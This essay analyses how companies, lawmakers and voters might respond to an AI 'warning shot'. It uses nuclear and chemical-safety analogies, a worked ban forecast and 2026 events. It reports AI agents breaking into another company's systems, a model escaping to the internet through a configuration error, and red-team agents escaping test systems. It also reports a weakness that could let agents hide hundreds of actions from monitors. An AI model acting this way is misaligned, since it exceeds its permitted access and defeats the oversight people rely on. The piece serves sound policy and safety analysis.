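*Preparing for a warning shot* argues that there is now less reason to assume, as early writers on AI risk often did, that a catastrophe would come without any public warning. It also argues that almost nobody is working on how to respond to a warning, especially an ambiguous one. Some visible harm now seems fairly likely, and OpenAI's agents already broke into another company's systems in July 2026. It is less certain that people will agree on how to interpret such harm.

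### Opposition and norms

Opponents of advanced AI already have considerable public sympathy. Aguirre cites polls in which a strong majority opposes building machines smarter than people. But the French public was also wary of nuclear power, and its wariness made little difference because opponents had no way to block the programme.

AI Impacts considers the power of social norms the lesson most likely to carry over to AI. A drug company that deliberately infected volunteers in defiance of regulators would have risked its existence, not just a fine. AI developers would be much more careful if people saw illegal AI work as equally villainous. However, the taboo on geoengineering research held when few scientists had built careers on the subject, whereas many researchers have already built careers on AI. Norms against breaking rules also work best when the rules have clear boundaries, which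 are hard to draw around something as vaguely defined as AI.

AI Impacts suggests considering a model like the ethics committees that review medical research, which have good reason to be cautious. By contrast, according to Barkett and colleagues, AI companies write, apply and enforce most of their own safety policies, and the expertise needed to check their systems accumulates inside them.

Allies strengthened the German anti-nuclear movement, and opponents of AI could seek allies among people who fear for their jobs or worry about discrimination by automated systems. But a movement that relies on one side of politics may lose support from the other.

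### Rivals who carry on

Barkett and colleagues argue that commercial competition and the rivalry between the United States and China together put AI developers under pressure that has few precedents outside wartime. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission has recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

The American decision to give up biological weapons suggests that a country reverses such a decision in response to rivals only if matching them would help. Aguirre thinks that matching rivals would not help in a race for AGI, because he expects that nobody will control it, whereas the racers assume that whoever builds it will. If leaders in Washington and Beijing came to agree with him, each would have a reason to stop whatever the other did.

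It will be hard to convince societies to simplify or give up advanced AI, because it may be very useful for a long time before it becomes uncontrollable. A commenter on Soares's essay quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, who contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which do not earn money. More powerful AI may earn more and more until it passes a threshold that nobody can predict.

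Nuclear diplomacy offers some guidance on what an agreement on AI would require. After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. According to an analysis by Boudreaux, summarised by Hatz, the Non-Proliferation Treaty did better because by then each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. Boudreaux thinks a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean.

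Partial restraint may also achieve less than it did with earlier technologies. If half the world's planned reactors go unbuilt, the danger falls by roughly half. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone, in which case restraint as successful as that over nuclear power would not be enough. If ten developers could build such a system and each independently had a 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all ten would hold back would be about 35 per cent.

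### Is simpler AI a substitute?

Simplification would mean building AI that does much of what people want without the combination of abilities that makes it dangerous. Anthony Aguirre defines AGI as a system with high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and prefers systems that lack at least one of these. A driverless car is autonomous and good at its task, but it can only drive. AlphaFold is better than people at predicting the shapes of proteins, and took about a 100,000th of the computation used to train GPT-4. Aguirre's chapter *Engineering the future*, in *Keep The Future Human*, recommends building many such tools while closing off AGI. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)*, he also recommends legal liability and limits on access.

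*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would have general intelligence but not agency, meaning the ability to act on the world in pursuit of goals. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability attached to each answer. Its training objective would not depend on its effects in the real world. It would also make predictions as if it did not exist, because a published forecast of an election, for example, can change how people vote.

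"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" argues that current systems tend to become more deceptive when trained with more computing power. It predicts that Scientist AI would instead become safer, because its training problem has a single best solution and more computation would bring the system closer to it. This argument is so far based only on a design and would need to be confirmed with a working system.

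Bengio and colleagues suggest that Scientist AI could help human researchers, help to build smarter systems safely, or act as a guardrail that blocks an agent's next action if it estimates that the action is too likely to cause harm. As a research assistant, it would be a good example of Kletz's inherently safer design, since it removes the hazard instead of containing it. As a guardrail, it would be a repair, and might encourage companies to use agents they would otherwise consider too dangerous.

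Whether simpler AI can substitute for AGI depends on who is buying. A patient who needs a new drug does not care whether an agent or a human scientist with a good tool discovered it. An employer who wants to replace staff needs a system that can do a whole job alone, which Aguirre says AGI offers and other AI does not. Simpler AI could therefore supply much of what the public hopes for from AI, but not what he thinks companies are racing to sell.

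Scientist AI resembles the CFC substitutes of the early 1980s. Researchers know roughly what to make, but nobody supplies it in quantity, and customers have little reason to wait while they can buy agents. CFC producers solved a similar problem only when governments limited CFCs. Unlike the substitute refrigerants, Scientist AI might also be turned into the hazardous product it was meant to replace, because programmers can make a language model into an agent by wrapping it in software that acts on its answers. The owner of a non-agentic AI would therefore have to make sure it stayed non-agentic, whereas a water plant that has removed its chlorine tanks can no longer have a large chlorine leak.

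### A worked forecast

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the probability that a leading AI country responds to a visible accident by banning the training of more capable general agents and keeps the ban for at least five years. The numbers below are illustrative. The starting probabilities come from rough counts, and nobody has measured the adjustments.

One possible reference class is the roughly thirty countries that had or wanted reactors when the three big nuclear accidents happened. Four of them (Sweden, Italy, Germany and Belgium), or about 13 per cent, decided to give up nuclear power between 1979 and 2011.

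The forecaster then adjusts for how AI differs. Suppose they divide the odds by four, giving 1 to 26, because private profit and state rivalry make a ban less likely, then double them to 2 to 26 because the small number of developers and chip makers makes a ban easier. The resulting probability is about 7 per cent.

The table repeats the calculation for two other classes. Governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and about ten countries have the bomb, so roughly 70 per cent of the programmes ended without a bomb. At least 225 of the roughly 14,000 American plants with large stocks of extremely hazardous chemicals had switched to safer alternatives within five years of the September 2001 attacks.

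| Reference class | Starting probability | After profit and rivalry | After few developers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nuclear weapons programmes | 70% | 37% | 54% |
| Countries with or near nuclear power | 13% | 4% | 7% |
| American plants with hazardous chemicals | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

The estimated chance of a ban ranges from under 1 per cent to over 50 per cent, depending almost entirely on which past cases are used as the reference class. Doubling or halving either adjustment would change each estimate by at most a factor of two. People who disagree about the chance of a ban should therefore argue mainly about which past cases are most like AI.

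None of these classes fits well. The weapons figure includes programmes that governments only considered, and none of those programmes had customers. The chemical plants mostly belonged to companies that were already trying to make a profit, so dividing their odds by four partly counts the same obstacle twice. Without the division, the result is about 3 per cent. The countries with reactors are the closest match, because they wanted what the technology supplied and had to respond to real accidents. But they could also burn coal or gas, so 7 per cent may be too high. Maas's longlist of about 160 cases cannot provide a starting probability, because he collected only cases of delay, restraint or abandonment.

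Two commenters on Soares's essay gave figures similar to the forecast above, but the match is a coincidence. One suggested a 10 per cent chance that governments would behave sensibly about AGI. The other's prediction market stood at 7 per cent on whether some event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028.

A ban in one country might not last if its main rival carried on. If the United States and China each had a 7 per cent chance of adopting a ban after such an accident and decided independently, both would do so after only about one accident in 200. But their decisions would probably not be independent. If a ban in one country gave the other a 50 per cent chance of following, both would stop after about 3.5 per cent of accidents, seven times as often.

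## How companies, lawmakers and voters answered the AI incidents of 2026

The forecast of a ban started from a visible accident in a leading AI country, and the United States has now had something close to such an accident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

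The heads of OpenAI and its main rival, Anthropic, have since warned that people could lose control of more capable systems, so the incidents fit the definition of a warning shot fairly well. The table sorts the main responses by type, starting with those that give up the least.

| Response | Type | What it covers | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Repair | Self-policing by AI companies | Signed 29 September; voluntary |
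| OpenAI's internet ban | Restriction | Training of its most advanced models | Introduced before training resumed |
| Local votes on data centres | Mostly restriction | New construction in some towns and counties | Approved |
| OpenAI's September pause | Moratorium | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Ended after 11 days |
| Anthropic's training delay | Moratorium | First stage of training its next model | Due to last until January at least |
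| Anthropic's waiting period | Moratorium | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model, on trial |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Moratorium and abandonment | Advanced AI for a time, superintelligence for good | In committee |

### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

After the September escape, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models with reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns from rewards, and stopped using those models internally. It resumed both on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

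During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped from isolated test systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and barred internet access during training. It also reported a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, and Brotli's developers released a corrected version.

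Like the pause on recombinant DNA, this one ended once the people who had called it trusted a safeguard. But OpenAI judged its own safeguards, without anything like the meeting at Asilomar. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but as of October the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

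Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said the pause hurt it competitively. But the pause lasted only 11 days, which is too short to show whether the company would hold back while a rival overtook it.

### Anthropic delays its next model

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model gains its basic abilities from data.

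Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei called the delay proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. Such a precaution is unusual among the historical cases, though it is hard to know whether Anthropic would have taken it if break-ins had not harmed its rival that year.

Anthropic is giving up some of its competitive position by pausing for six weeks. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports Amodei's statement that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose about half of it in six weeks. However, UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic's smaller research projects are continuing and will make up some of the lost time. Customers have also still received new models. Anthropic released Claude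 Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026).

The staff transfers may matter more than the date. Dozens of technical employees have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are following. Anthropic could restart pretraining in a day, but those employees cannot work on it while doing this other work.

Anthropic had gone public on 19 November in a share sale that raised $81.3 billion. Its shares rose by more than 10 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, after falling the week before. Other news may have moved the price, but investors do not seem to have treated the delay as a serious loss. This is some evidence against the simplest argument from competition, that investors punish any company that slows down. The evidence would be stronger if the delay had kept a profitable product off the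 market.

Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait after it trains any model that advances the frontier. During that time, its researchers may use the model for safety work but not to make future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days.

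If a company finished a new frontier model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of capability research about 16 per cent of the time, and a 60-day wait about 67 per cent. With a 90-day wait, researchers couldn't use a model until its successor was finished, so no model could help build the next one. Anthropic's own rule is therefore much weaker than the one it recommends for everybody. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that Amodei presents the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

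### What the companies asked governments to do

On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, both companies asked for rules for the whole industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law for the companies with the most advanced models. They would have to assess the risks before training a model, before using it internally and before selling it. They would also have to accept outside audits and give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. The law would also impose the waiting period and let regulators block a model whose safety has not kept up with its abilities.

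Most of these responses try to fix problems while AI development continues. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing development infeasible and undesirable. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build the technology first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that safe development was possible.

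A few hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to cap how far superintelligence can exceed human capabilities. The cap would rise in steps, and companies would have to prove their safeguards before each one. They doubt that alignment, meaning that an AI system reliably pursues the goals its developers intend, would be enough, because people might still be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding.

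Neither company has proposed a value for its thresholds. According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist suggested in November that the industry could use perplexity as a common measure of ability. Perplexity is easy to compute because it measures how well a model predicts text, but a regulator can't tell from it whether the model can break into a network, which is closer to what worried people in July.

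David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out small ones. He argues that makers of small custom models, unlike large laboratories, cannot absorb the fixed costs of compliance. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) replies that small models carry risks too, especially when anyone can download and alter them. Amodei's outline would exempt smaller companies, which partly answers Sacks's objection but does not address the risks of small models.

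The proposals could still have value even if they are self-interested. DuPont supported limits on CFCs partly for commercial reasons, and the limits worked. But the comparison is weakened by the fact that DuPont had another product to sell, while OpenAI and Anthropic are asking for permission to continue with the same product under supervision.

The writer Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of Amodei's principles but doubts they would constrain a company that wanted to evade them. Laboratories already test their models before release, so requiring tests changes little unless someone can act on a bad result. He also reports that evaluators are not getting the full access Anthropic and OpenAI promised, because both companies want to protect trade secrets.

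Zvi asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. If he would, rivalry is the main obstacle, and an international agreement could remove it. Amodei's other two reasons suggest that he would still object even if China agreed to a pause, although he has not said so.

### A voluntary accord in Washington

On 29 September the leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House in which they promised to police themselves. Amodei writes that the accord recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. VandeHei and Allen point out that eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, Congress had passed no new law and there was no real enforcement.

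The accord resembles the approach of the water plants that improved the locks and cameras around their chlorine. Both keep the hazard and rely on its owner to guard it. The arrangement is weaker for AI because outsiders can't check a company's safeguards as easily as a neighbour could check whether a plant had built a fence.

Lotz writes that state governments have done more than Congress to regulate AI. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to describe how they manage serious risks. Zvi complains that Anthropic wrote one description for the law and kept a separate policy that it treats as the real one. A company can therefore comply without telling the state much about how it makes decisions. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum and let states go further in most areas, while some politicians in Washington want federal law to override state laws.

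The AI measures closest to becoming law in early December may be ones that restrict other countries. Lawmakers were negotiating over three bills to tighten export controls on chips and other technology, and hoped to attach them to a defence bill that had to pass before the end of the year. Amodei supports all three. The bills might reduce the pressure on American companies by slowing Chinese ones, but they would not require any American developer to hold back.

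### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Only one of the proposals in Congress would go as far as abandonment. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September, according to Teknófilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno* (2026). It is S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House.

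The bill combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban. The pause would apply to any AI system whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that officials would adjust every year. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such a system, except to remove dangerous abilities or disable it, and they could not release one that was still unpublished. The pause would last until a new federal department was running and had set rules and a process for reviewing models.

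The threshold is low, about equal to Aguirre's estimate of the computation used to train GPT-4. About 4,300 of the chips in his example could perform that much computation in 90 days at full capacity, and many companies besides the leading developers could afford that many. The ban on fine-tuning would also apply to firms that adapt large models they did not train. A government that wanted to benefit from the small number of leading developers would do better with a higher threshold, although the rule would then not cover powerful systems that need less computation.

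The permanent ban applies to superintelligence, which Sanders and Casar define in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The definition includes systems that someone could easily modify to do either. According to Teknófilo, the ban also covers certain "precursor" abilities, such as resisting shutdown, substantially speeding up AI research or entering protected infrastructure without permission. The break-ins of 2026 suggest that some existing systems can already enter protected infrastructure this way. The ban might therefore remove AI that companies use today, which would be a much bigger sacrifice than giving up a machine nobody has built.

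Decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Other employees could be barred from the industry for ten years, and a company could forfeit its licence and the assets connected with the offence. These penalties would create the strong stigma that seems to have deterred drug companies from unauthorised trials, if prosecutors could prove a particular model's capabilities.

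The bill was still in committee in early November, as Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) reports. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, and Sanders plans to reintroduce this one in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Democrats won both chambers in November and will control them by then, which makes some safety law more likely. But President Trump, who wants the United States to lead in AI, could veto a ban, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

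Sanders opposed AI before the incidents. He and other lawmakers had proposed a moratorium on new data centres earlier in the year. The incidents gave people who already wanted to restrict the technology a better opportunity to do so, as had happened with the Greens in Germany.

### Voters limit data centres

On 3 November, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centres, the buildings that house the computers for AI and other online services. They favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than a thousand people.

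Other counts vary. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites research that found voters approved 44 restrictive measures, 21 of them in Ohio. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) cites a full-year count of 46 of 47 from the election website Ballotpedia. Some early reports counted only about 33. These differences do not change the overall result, which was extremely one-sided.

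Many of the data-centre measures that voters approved were milder than the construction bans or halts to all planned facilities that Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) describes. Several apply only to data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power, or last only 180 days, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counted at least six places that voted specifically for a ban. One of the strictest measures, in Kansas, forbids for ten years any data centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it.

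The voters' motives were mostly local. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use and the economic effects of AI development among their concerns. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) adds noise from data centers and warns against treating the votes as support for a ban on superintelligence. A voter who fears a higher electricity bill may not object to the same data center in another state.

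Polls also found widespread concern about local data centres. In May, two months before the Hugging Face break-in, Gallup reported that a majority of Americans had concerns about data centres in their area. In August, a survey published by Heatmap found that 75 per cent opposed data centres in their communities. An Ohio poll released in October put local opposition at 55 per cent. These polls used different questions and samples, so they cannot show whether opposition grew after the incidents. They also measured opinions about buildings rather than about whether companies can control their models. A poll taken just after the midterms found that more than half of voters considered AI and data centres a major or crucial factor, but it did not separate the two. After Three Mile Island, by contrast, pollsters could compare support for nuclear plants themselves before and after the accident.

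People who oppose data centres for local reasons could still slow AI, much as local opposition seems to have made reactors more expensive in some American states. If enough places limit data centres, computing power could become more expensive. For now, demand remains strong and developers can build elsewhere. Owners of finished data centres may gain, because new limits protect them from competitors and could let them charge higher rents.

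### Did anyone make AI simpler?

OpenAI's decision to bar internet access during training seems to fit Kletz's advice to remove a hazard instead of guarding it, since an agent with no connection cannot attack a company on the other side of the world. The system becomes simpler if OpenAI removes the physical link. But blocking the link with software would add another safeguard, and OpenAI's own agents had just escaped through flaws in that kind of software.

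Anthropic now trains and runs its most sensitive models only on computing clusters with tightly restricted access. It is also replacing outside software with its own programs where it can, to depend on fewer suppliers. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Claude, the company's AI model, has sped up this work, so Anthropic is making itself safer partly by having AI write more of its software. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and other software companies fell on the news, presumably because investors expected other firms to replace outside software too.

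Some of the repairs were to systems that AI threatens. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were worried enough to form an emergency review group. When Dutch campaigners demonstrated an attack on voting machines, the government gave up the machines. The attack found by Claude has instead led people to re-examine the encryption, since giving up one company's model would not protect it for long if others can find the same attack.

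### Repair so far

The responses of 2026 most resemble most countries' responses to Chernobyl. The people in charge kept the technology, fixed the faults they had found and accepted more supervision. The pauses were short or limited to one stage of training, and both companies kept selling new models. Unlike reactor operators, though, AI companies publicly asked governments to limit them, and many of their employees wanted to go further. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release.

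A more hopeful comparison is with DuPont, which changed its position on CFCs a year before the Montreal Protocol. If the comparison holds, the appeals of November 2026 are an early stage of something stronger. So far, though, no company has endorsed a numerical limit that would stop its next model, and none has a safer substitute that it would rather sell.

The absence of a ban by early December is weak evidence that there will not be one. Of the six nuclear decisions compared earlier, only the two in 2011 came within five months of an accident. If a third of all bans came that quickly, a forecaster who gave a ban a 7 per cent chance in July should have lowered it only to about 5 per cent by now, before accounting for the election or other changes.

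Events in 2027 could count much more strongly against the view that AI will follow the usual course of repair. Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if its safety work is not good enough by January. If it did so for many months while a rival sold a better model, it would be showing restraint at a clear commercial cost. A federal law that stopped training above a threshold would be stronger evidence, particularly if Congress passed it over a veto and companies could not satisfy it with paperwork. Data-centre limits would also matter if they spread far enough to delay training runs, even though most people who voted for them were thinking about their electricity bills.
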